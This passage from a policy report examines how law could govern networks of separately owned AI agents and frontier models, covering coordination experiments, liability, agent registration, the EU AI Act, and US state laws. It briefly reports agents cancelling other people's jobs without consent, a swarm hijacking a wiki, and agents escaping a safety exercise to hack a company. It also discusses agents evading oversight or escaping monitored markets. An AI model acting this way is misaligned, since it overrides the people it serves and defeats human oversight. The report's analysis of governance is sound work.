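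These signs would be hard to interpret. Any two agents with different passwords can do something together that neither can do alone, so much depends on how broad the range of tasks has to be to count. A cluster with heavy traffic may just be an airline's booking system. Spotting the signs would also require a view of the whole network, which nobody has on the open internet.

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models mathematically how agents might begin to organise themselves. The agents meet in pairs, and each chooses to go or to give way. If one goes and the other gives way, the one that goes gets 6 points and the other gets 2. If both give way they get 3 each, and if both go they lose 1 each. Agents that can't tell who should go end up choosing at random with equal odds, and average 2.5 points. Pairs that reliably split the roles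 average 4 points per agent.

In the model, each agent carries a visible but blurred record of its past choices, which gives agents a clue about who should go. An agent that has usually gone looks likely to go again, so small differences between agents can reinforce themselves. Whether they do depends on the product of four quantities: how long the records last, how well agents can interpret them, how clearly agents can see them, and how strongly convention links record to role. If the product is above 1, stable roles appear without anyone assigning them, and if it is below 1, the differences fade.

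When agents have several kinds of encounter, roles may appear one after another or nearly all at once. Puelma Touzel shows that faint correlations between agents' records could indicate in advance which to expect. These agents follow a simple formula, and taking turns is much simpler than general intelligence. The model is still useful to a regulator because it identifies two points of control that a platform's operator can influence, which are how long the records last and how clearly agents see them.

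### How well separately owned agents work together

The best experimental evidence so far counts against the hypothesis. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several people wanted more of something than was available. The scenarios included researchers sharing an overnight computing budget, patients needing urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, programmers trying to get corrected code into a product before a deadline, and groups placing a joint food order or booking a trip. In some runs one agent served everyone, and in the others each person had a separate agent, with or without a way to exchange messages. They normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement and used up to five models from three companies.

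The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome. In the third and fourth columns, the agents could exchange messages.

| Task | One agent for everyone | One agent per person | One agent per person, with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | Beat the single agent in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
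| Booking urgent appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The separate agents failed in several ways. In the budget scenarios, many agents in large groups did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen instead cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without their consent, about four to seven times per run. In the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order. But in a third to a half of the runs, that agent submitted the order before the message appeared in the text it was working from.

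These failures often had simple fixes, so a network that seems too inept to overthrow a government today could become more capable. At the clinic, better instructions were enough. For the group dinner orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases that had failed and blocked checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of those reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. A platform could easily adopt such a rule to please its customers and unintentionally make its agents more capable as a group. No single fix worked everywhere, though. Putting one agent in charge helped greatly with the computing budget but not with the group orders.

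*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that a still smaller change helped groups of agents using a Gemini model complete more jobs. Each group had nine agents sharing a resource, and could complete up to eight jobs. The groups completed 5.04 jobs on average. Giving every agent in a group the same number raised the average to only 5.50, but giving each a different number raised it to 7.25. The different numbers gave the agents a way to make different choices without making any agent more capable. Another model, Haiku, chose the same option whatever number it received.

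Neither experiment tests the patchwork hypothesis directly. Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that one agent could handle, and the agents in a group did not have complementary specialities. They came closer to measuring the loss from having separate owners, which the gains from specialisation would have to exceed. Hostile members could increase that loss on an open network. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive agent cut the accuracy of a debating group by 10 to 40 percentage points.

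### Who could have known, and who could have stopped it

Suppose 5,000 agents with different owners trade on an exchange and together become able to shut down a country's payment system. One agent finds flaws in banking software and sells them. Another writes programs that exploit flaws, supposedly for security tests. A third rents out servers, and a fourth coordinates projects for anyone who pays.

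The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, would be an awkward fit because it treats each relationship as one party carrying out another's instructions. But *AI Agents are not ready* explains that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an AI agent does.

Each user knows what they asked for and can usually switch their agent off. But the owner of the flaw-finding agent may have asked it only to earn some money from security research, and switching off one of 5,000 agents achieves little if another can replace it. It would be fair to punish a user who set a reckless task or ignored a warning, but it would be hard to justify punishing the rest.

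M's developer knows roughly what M can do alone. If the developer runs M on its own machines, it can also examine requests and close accounts. It may be able to connect accounts that seem unrelated, as Anthropic evidently did before accusing Alibaba. But if the 5,000 agents run models from four companies, each company sees only part of the activity. If M's weights are open, the developer sees none of the activity and cannot intervene after publishing them. A law that held the developer responsible would therefore have to judge the decision to publish by what the developer could have known at the time.

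The author of a scaffold decides whether an agent can hire other agents, create new ones or spend money without asking its owner, so requiring safe default settings is reasonable. But authors who give their scaffolds away have little idea who uses them, and users can change the settings.

A cloud company knows how much computing each customer rents and can cut off any of them. But it may not know what their software is doing, and 5,000 small customers would look like ordinary business, even in the records that the UK bill would require.

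The exchange's operator is in the best position to intervene, because it can see who trades with whom, notice that one agent has begun to coordinate hundreds of others, and suspend that agent. But the operator may not know what the agents do with their purchases, and agents that meet on the exchange can continue dealing with each other elsewhere.

A network may also have no exchange. Reid and colleagues distinguish networks whose members accept common rules from open environments, where agents meet on the public internet and no single authority governs them all. In an open environment, nobody has an exchange operator's view of the network or its power to suspend a member. Reid and colleagues also warn that some harms result from many individually reasonable actions, so a victim has no decisive contributor to sue.

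Many owners could also train a single model together. One of the 16-chip clusters that MIRI's treaty leaves unmonitored would need two years for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand of them would need about 17.5 hours if they lost no time exchanging data, or about a week at a tenth of full efficiency. Together they would count as one illegal cluster, but inspectors would have to find a thousand small sites. Responsibility would be clearer than in a market, because the participants would have joined a common project and somebody would have to divide the work and combine the results.

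### Registering agents

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that governments register both the most advanced models and autonomous agents. If the law made users or developers liable, an agent's registration would identify a person or company whom a claimant could serve with legal papers. American states already require something similar of companies. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country.

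That duty would let officials disable an agent commercially by cancelling its registration. Law-abiding businesses would have to stop dealing with it, and it would lose most of its economic value. Officials could also cancel a model's registration, if customers' software checked its status each time they used it. Hadfield also thinks that agents may eventually need to become legal persons, able to own property and be sued, with assets or insurance to pay claims. A victim could then sue an agent whose owner had disappeared, but someone harmed by a patchwork would still face 5,000 separate defendants.

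A register is better at showing who owns an agent than whether a group of agents is dangerous. It would also be incomplete. Reid and colleagues note that commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own machines have no such issuer. One person can also create many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Cancelling an identity is also difficult, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might rely on it. The off-switch depends on businesses that obey the law, so it would have little effect on agents that trade only with other unregistered agents.

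Some kinds of record could help a patchwork to form. In Puelma Touzel's model, agents organise themselves more readily when their records last longer and others can see them more clearly. A public reputation score is close to this kind of record, while a registration number that identifies an owner is not. Tomašev and colleagues recommend reputation systems to exclude agents that break trust.

### Duties on markets and computing companies

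Tomašev and colleagues would put many of the duties on the markets where agents trade. They propose four layers of safeguards, on the principle that each will sometimes fail:

- **Market design.** Agents trade in an enclosure with controlled connections to the outside world. Each has an identity tied to a legal owner, and pays a deposit before taking on risky work, which it forfeits if it causes harm through malice or negligence. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity surges.
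- **Baseline agent safety.** Every agent must meet minimum standards before it joins. It must resist manipulation by other agents, for example, and authorised overseers must be able to stop it.
- **Monitoring and oversight.** Independent people and software watch for intelligence cores and sudden jumps in ability, and testers regularly attack the market to find weaknesses.
- **Regulation.** Outside the market, governments set rules on liability, insurance and how much power or computing one group may accumulate, and coordinate with other countries.

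They suggest that such a market might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch trades more easily than they can interpret a neural network. The argument is plausible for agents that stay in the market. But the market is valuable only if its agents can affect the outside world, and every connection that lets them do so is also a possible way out. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so owners would have a reason to prefer a market with fewer checks.

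Payment companies could enforce some rules even where no market operator exists. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. A government could require payment companies to refuse payments from unregistered agents, and there are few enough large payment companies for it to inspect them. Agents could still avoid these rules by paying one another in cryptocurrency or bartering services.

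Cloud companies could face a similar duty to check that customers have registered their agents, and to share signs that many accounts are working together. This would cover large operations fairly well, but not people running open models on their own chips.

Speed is another problem. Reid and colleagues warn that no single operator could halt a failure spreading across several platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for trying. Legislation could let an official order all the operators to stop at once, and could protect companies that obeyed from lawsuits.

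### Sharing liability

Governments could instead make everyone in the network pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the attack on the payment system costs $10 billion. An equal split among 5,000 owners would be $2 million each, which most individuals could not pay. If the law made each participant liable for the whole amount, victims would pursue the richest, probably a model developer or a cloud company. Those companies would have a strong reason to police their customers, or to refuse agents altogether.

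American courts have faced a similar problem with medicines. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed a woman harmed by DES, a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy, to sue several manufacturers even though she could not tell which one had made the pills. Each would pay in proportion to its market share, which was reasonable because the companies had sold essentially the same drug. Such a measure would fit a network of agents less well, since the agent that coordinates the others may matter far more than one that translates their messages.

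Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single legal person without dividing the blame among its employees. They think lawmakers could create a similar legal status for groups of agents. This would suit a group with stable members and shared assets better than a market whose members change every hour.

For the purposes of a ban, the greater weakness of liability is that courts award damages only after the harm, and no court could collect them from a network that had overthrown the government. Compulsory insurance would act earlier, since an insurer could refuse to cover an agent that lacked basic controls. But insurers base their prices on past losses, and there is no record of losses from patchwork AGI.

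### Forbidding something nobody planned

A critic could object that a market is not an agent, since it has no intentions and cannot obey an order. Tomašev and colleagues themselves describe AGI of this kind as a "state of affairs", not an entity. A ban forbids people to do something, and here nobody has done it. Punishing an owner for a result they could not foresee would be unjust and deter no one. The human economy also does things that no individual could do, such as building airliners. A law against any network with superhuman ability might therefore forbid the economy once agents did enough of the work.

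Governments often control results that nobody planned by regulating what contributes to them. They reduce smog, for example, by limiting what each car emits. Lawmakers could similarly leave patchwork AGI undefined and restrict the connections between agents that might produce it. They could require a licence to run an exchange for agents, or forbid an agent to hire more than a certain number of others without its owner's approval. Tomašev and colleagues suggest making agents that run code go through a monitored gateway to reach agents with access to data. Rules like these specify which act is illegal and who is liable, and people can know whether they are complying.

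This answers the complaint about fairness better than it answers doubts about whether the rules would work. Halving every car's emissions roughly halves the total, but nobody knows whether halving the connections between agents would halve what they can do together. If abilities appear suddenly at a threshold, as roles can in Puelma Touzel's model, a rule might have almost no effect until it was strict enough, and then a very large effect.

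Connections between agents are also hard to define. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a connection, including a shared file. Paliskara and colleagues mention an incident in which a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki. Any page that agents can edit could carry messages between them, so a law covering every such channel would restrict much of the internet.

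Regulating these networks would restrict the links that make agents useful. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight and move a dental appointment needs it to deal with an airline and a dentist, either of which may use an agent too. But these tasks don't require the agent to create hundreds of others or rent a thousand chips. A legislature could start by requiring approval for those two things, which would have little effect on ordinary users.

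## How EU and US law already divide duties between models, systems and developers

Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states have already had to choose whether their rules apply to models, systems or companies. Most of these rules require companies to assess and report risks, so they are only indirect evidence about a ban. But companies have to apply the laws' definitions to real products, and the laws answer several questions that the ban proposals leave open.

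### The EU's rules for systems and for models

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated systems according to their purpose, so software that sorted job applications would face stricter rules than software that recommended films. ChatGPT and similar tools, which have no single purpose, did not fit that scheme when they became popular in late 2022. In a guide to legal definitions of AI, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues recount that negotiators argued until the last minute about how to include general-purpose models. The final law has one set of rules for systems and another for models.

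The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. This covers both a spam filter and a fleet of agents. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can form part of many products. A general-purpose AI system uses such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. M would be a general-purpose model, and a chatbot that runs M would be a general-purpose system. According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The Act has no separate category for agents, but M with a scaffold and a browser fits the definition of a system.

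None of these definitions contains a number, but guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 suggest that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not count even if its training exceeded that level, while an unusually versatile model counts even if its training fell below it. Lenhart and colleagues point out that the guidelines never explain what "competently" means.

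Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, Article 51 includes a model in this group if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, though a developer can try to show that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users. It also lists the model's autonomy, scalability and access to tools, which depend partly on the system around the model.

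The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training examples. Several training runs on one model therefore add up, whereas MIRI's draft treaty leaves unclear whether they do. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

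The Act treats private use of a system differently from private use of a model. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that Article 2 covers anyone who places a system on the market or puts it into service, but covers model providers only when they place a model on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. A bank that builds a system to decide who gets loans is therefore subject to the Act even if it never sells the system.

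A laboratory that trains M and uses it only for research has no such duties, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The preamble narrows this exception by treating M as on the market when a company builds it into its own system, unless the company uses M for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. A secret project to build a superintelligence could meet those conditions for a long time.

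A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force in July 2026. It postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Commission's AI Office now alone oversees a system if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Under this rule, OpenAI's model and its ChatGPT service would normally have the same supervisor, whereas a start-up's agent built on OpenAI's model would usually have a national one. Supervision therefore depends partly on who developed the system, even though the law is organised around products.

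### When someone else changes the model

A company that changes another developer's model can take over some of that developer's duties. Under a rough test suggested in the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Many developers keep that training figure secret. A company that can't find or estimate it should instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

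For an original that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a third is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost around $50 million. The one-third threshold is much more lenient than the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, and most businesses that adapt models will never come close to it. A developer's own later training does not create a new model, because the guidelines treat everything the developer does after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Officials therefore don't have to decide when M has changed enough to count as a new model.

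A different test, which does not involve compute, applies to changes to systems. Somebody can become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying one or by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Lenhart and colleagues give the example of a schoolteacher who uses a language model to evaluate pupils. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would then be the provider of a high-risk system and responsible for the required paperwork.

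Neither test covers a scaffold that greatly increases what M can do if it leaves M's weights unchanged, and so uses no training compute, and has no high-risk purpose such as hiring or lending. The scaffold's author would be the provider of a system, but would have few duties.

### How model tests include the rest of the system

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the Act's use of the word "model" was becoming a problem, since systems and agents might replace models as important sources of risk. Caputo noted that the drafters of the Code of Practice were trying to fix this. The Code, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the model rules. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show that it complies in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety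 and security chapter.

That chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk, not to people who build systems from those models. But according to its recitals, those developers should consider the software others may foreseeably build around a model and the computing power available when it runs. Testers must make a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities, which can mean adjusting the scaffold, the tools and the inference compute. The tests should match both the conditions in which customers will use the model and the resources of people likely to misuse it. The Code also suggests lighter tests at set points during a model's life, which a developer can define by inference compute or by what the model has access to.

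The Code therefore puts into practice much of the compromise between regulating models and regulating systems, by having the developer of M test it as the system it could foreseeably become. The Code sets no fixed budget for the testers, which is tolerable because a test usually results in a safety measure. If the result could make M illegal, developers and officials would argue over how much time and money the test should involve.

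Officials can also examine more than the weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to source code, weights and the machines that host a model. The Commission can also demand to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running. It may ask for every kind of access that the developer's employees have, and may require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. A law that names models can evidently let inspectors examine the system closely too, at least when the developer runs both.

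The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. This would stop a developer from selling M but might not stop it from running M in its own laboratory.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws combine a threshold for the model with a threshold for the company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, came first. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

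Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts about a model when they release it, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights. A laboratory with no revenue could train a model with 10²⁷ operations and keep it private without ever having to write a framework.

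The statute's definition of an "artificial intelligence model" begins with "an engineered or machine-based system" and continues in words very close to the EU's definition of an AI system. It is broad enough that a lawyer could argue that M and its scaffold are together one model. But that reading fits poorly with the rest of the statute, which defines frontier models by the amount of compute used to train them and refers separately to combining a model with other software.

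New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same two thresholds as California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires large developers to register from 2027, and to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, but does not have to test the model.

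All three laws count the operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes towards the 10²⁶ threshold. A model that takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train and 5 × 10²⁵ in later training is therefore a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. None of the laws counts inference after training.

California and New York seem to treat a company that modifies another developer's model more leniently than the EU does. Under their definitions, a frontier developer must itself have used enough compute to meet the threshold. Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and adds 6 × 10²⁵. That is more than a third of the original compute, so in the EU the company becomes a provider. In California it probably isn't a frontier developer, although a court might decide that the original training counts too. If the original developer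 substantially modifies its own model, it has to publish a new report when it releases the modified version. A large developer's framework has to explain how it decides whether a change is substantial, so the developer largely decides when the model has become a new version.

All three states cover internal use more directly than the EU does. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The developer must review its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house, and normally sends the state a confidential summary of any internal-use assessment every three months. The duty to have a framework can begin as soon as a large company starts training, so the law can apply to a superintelligence project before it reaches customers.

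The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Harm from a model combined with other software counts only if the model materially contributed. If it did, its developer can't avoid responsibility by blaming the scaffold.

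The rules on incident reports are narrower still. When OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, the event might not have met the legal definition of a critical safety incident. Without deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale, an incident qualifies only if a model deceived its developer to subvert controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it, and there must be evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk.

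Federal law has mostly consisted of executive orders. President Biden's order of October 2023 covered models that showed dangerous abilities or "could be easily modified to exhibit" them, almost the same words that Sanders and Casar used three years later. It left the technical details to the Department of Commerce and used 10²⁶ operations as a temporary threshold, with a separate threshold for data centres. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in June 2026 signed one creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would use the same compute threshold as the states.

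The table compares the main rules. For the EU's model rules, it shows those for models with systemic risk.

| Law | What triggers it | Who has the duty | What they assess | Internal use | Later modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systems | Selling a system or putting it into service; strictness depends on its purpose | Providers and deployers | Risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse | Counts | Counts if substantial, or if it creates a high-risk purpose |
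| EU, models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Model's provider | Systemic risks, including from foreseeable scaffolds under the Code | Mostly doesn't count before the model reaches the market | Another company becomes a provider above about a third of the original compute |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | Model's developer | Catastrophic risk, under the company's own framework | Counts for large developers | Developer's own training counts |
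| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same, plus an audit of compliance | Same as California | Same as California |

### The five arrangements under these laws

Suppose a developer used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train M, has $2 billion in revenue, and sells access to M in the EU and all three states. When M answers one question, every law in the table applies to the developer, though the EU's system rules require little for an ordinary chatbot.

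When M works for a day as an agent, its developer still has its duties, and under the Code the developer should have tested M with similar tools. In the EU, the firm that wrote the scaffold also has duties as the provider of a system, but these are light unless the agent does something on the high-risk list, such as screening job applicants. The American laws place no duties on that firm or on the customer who gave M a password.

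None of the laws bases duties on how many copies of a model are running. If a developer runs 10,000 copies on one problem, as OpenAI did with the Navier–Stokes equations, the states' rules on extensive internal use should apply. A customer who rents 10,000 copies has no equivalent duty. The developer may have considered such use, since the Code lists running a model in parallel among the sources of risk, but it may not have tested the customer's particular arrangement.

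Under EU law, a company that leaves most of its work to M is a deployer. If M decides whom to hire or who gets credit, the high-risk rules will require human oversight once they take effect. Those rules apply to each use separately, so nobody has to report that M now makes nearly all of the company's decisions, or show that the company could still run without M. The American laws apply only to companies that train models, so they don't cover this company.

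The laws are weakest when thousands of owners run agents that trade with one another. Each agent is a system under EU law, but no provider or deployer is responsible for the market as a whole. New York and Illinois define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", but this does not cover strangers who happen to trade with one another. M's developer would have to foresee the danger alone, and New York's law expressly allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. If the agents ran small models instead of M, the American laws would not apply at all, however capable the agents were together. The focus on a single incident also limits the laws, because agents could gradually take over important decisions without causing any one disaster.

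### What carries over to a ban

These laws are good evidence that governments can write thresholds that large companies understand. A developer knows its revenue and can estimate its training compute before a run. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions each year. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The same tests would be sensible for the wording of a ban.

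These laws are weaker evidence that the thresholds would hold up if developers tried to evade them. A developer that crosses 10²⁶ operations has to publish documents and assess risks, which costs little compared with the roughly $100 million it spent on training. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, about 1% of that. Few companies would redesign a model to avoid such duties. If crossing the threshold meant losing the model, a company would have good reason to split its training between partners, shift computation from training to inference, or dispute how officials counted the operations.

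Misclassifying a model also matters less in a disclosure law than in a ban. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and describes the extra compliance work as a burden on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. A ban with the same threshold would prohibit those models. As training becomes more efficient, the threshold would also miss a growing number of dangerous models.

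The EU can correct this faster because the Commission can change its threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an early version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators replaced that power with a yearly report of recommendations. Only the legislature can now change California's threshold. A ban would need an arrangement closer to the EU's.

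New York and Illinois prohibit large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and New York charges $1,000 for each day it is missing. This is only registration, but a legislature could turn it into a licensing system by requiring officials to approve a model before the developer starts training it. The legislature would also have to set a standard for refusing a licence, which would be difficult.

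The first version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to a ban. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that it prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended Act dropped this prohibition, along with a clause that counted models distilled from frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the changes brought New York into line with California and made it easier for companies to operate in both states. The amendments show that legislators readily gave up the parts most relevant to a ban, but not that the original rules were unworkable, since no court ever had to apply them.

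The best example of a prohibition is a new EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids providers to sell a system intended to create such images. It also forbids them to sell one that foreseeably and repeatably does so, unless they have taken reasonable precautions. Those precautions must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them that don't require significant technical changes. Users break the law only if they use a system to create such images.

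This ban divides responsibility sensibly between the people who build a system and those who use it, but the preamble explicitly leaves providers free to develop the underlying technical ability. A court can recognise a forbidden image and act against whoever made it, so the law need not apply until a system reaches the market. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence want to forbid the ability itself, even in a system that nobody has sold or misused.

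Governments are another large exception. The EU's definition of a provider includes public authorities, but the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. New York and Illinois define a "person" as nongovernmental, and all three states exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A ban would have to drop those exclusions to cover government projects.

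The EU's one-third test and the states' 10²⁶ threshold for later changes to a model measure only how much training someone adds. They would therefore miss a change that greatly increased the model's ability with little extra training.

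## How much capability can be added to a model after training

The more a good scaffold and a large computing budget can add to a model's capabilities after training, the more a law that measures only training will miss. In experiments with fixed weights, the gains have ranged from almost nothing to a sevenfold increase in the length of task a model can finish.

### How the same weights can give better results

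M does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token it produces, so if it has to answer at once, it must solve the whole problem with that amount. When it writes out its working, each line becomes input for the next, which lets M solve the problem in stages and sometimes detect a mistake.

An operator can also run M many times on one problem. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But the operator needs a way to recognise the right answer, such as a program that tests submitted code, because an answer picked at random from the 50 is still right only 5% of the time. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, which makes the gain smaller.

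Tools take over steps that M does badly. A calculator multiplies exactly, and a search engine supplies facts that aren't in the weights. Memory helps with long jobs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold may replace the oldest part of the record with a summary. M can then continue for days, though the summary may leave out something M needs later.

A better scaffold can make M check its work as it goes. If a job has 20 steps and M gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the job correctly only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the scaffold catches every error and lets M retry each failed step once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole job 95% of the time. Real scaffolds miss some errors, so the improvement is smaller.

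Routing uses a program to send each request to whichever of several models is most likely to handle it well. The combined product can therefore outperform every model in it, even though none of them has been improved.

Fine-tuning M on thousands of examples of skilful browsing changes its weights, unlike simply connecting it to a browser, and regulators applying a law on training can at least count the operations that fine-tuning takes. Companies usually do both, which makes it hard to work out how much the scaffold contributed by comparing an old product with a new one.

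### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares many of these techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Prompting a model to reason step by step, for example, had a gain of more than 9 on many tests. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that reasoned step by step would therefore do at least as well on those tests as one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP that answered immediately.

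| Technique | Changes the weights? | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | No | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times as much |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | No | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times as much |
| An agent that plans and learns from failed attempts | No | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times as much |
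| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Yes | More than 20 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates | No change |

Davidson and colleagues compared published scores rather than running their own experiments. They often estimated a gain by finding a small improved model that beat a larger ordinary one, which gives only a minimum. Most of the gains also apply to a narrow range of tasks. For example, a calculator helps a model with arithmetic but not translation, whereas more training tends to help with nearly everything. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because developers train models to reason step by step, so a user would probably gain much less by asking for it.

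### Experiments that change the computing budget

More recent experiments hold the model fixed and vary what surrounds it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with one simple scaffold and much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit as many answers as it liked. In half of the attempts, the model was told after each submission whether it was right.

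The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above its usual level. The last column shows that gain divided by the size of the increase, assuming scores rise by the same amount each time the budget grows tenfold.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
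| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks done by typed command) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores seem unresponsive to larger token budgets in the raw figures only because testers already use large budgets for it. Scores were still rising for all six models when the tokens ran out. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

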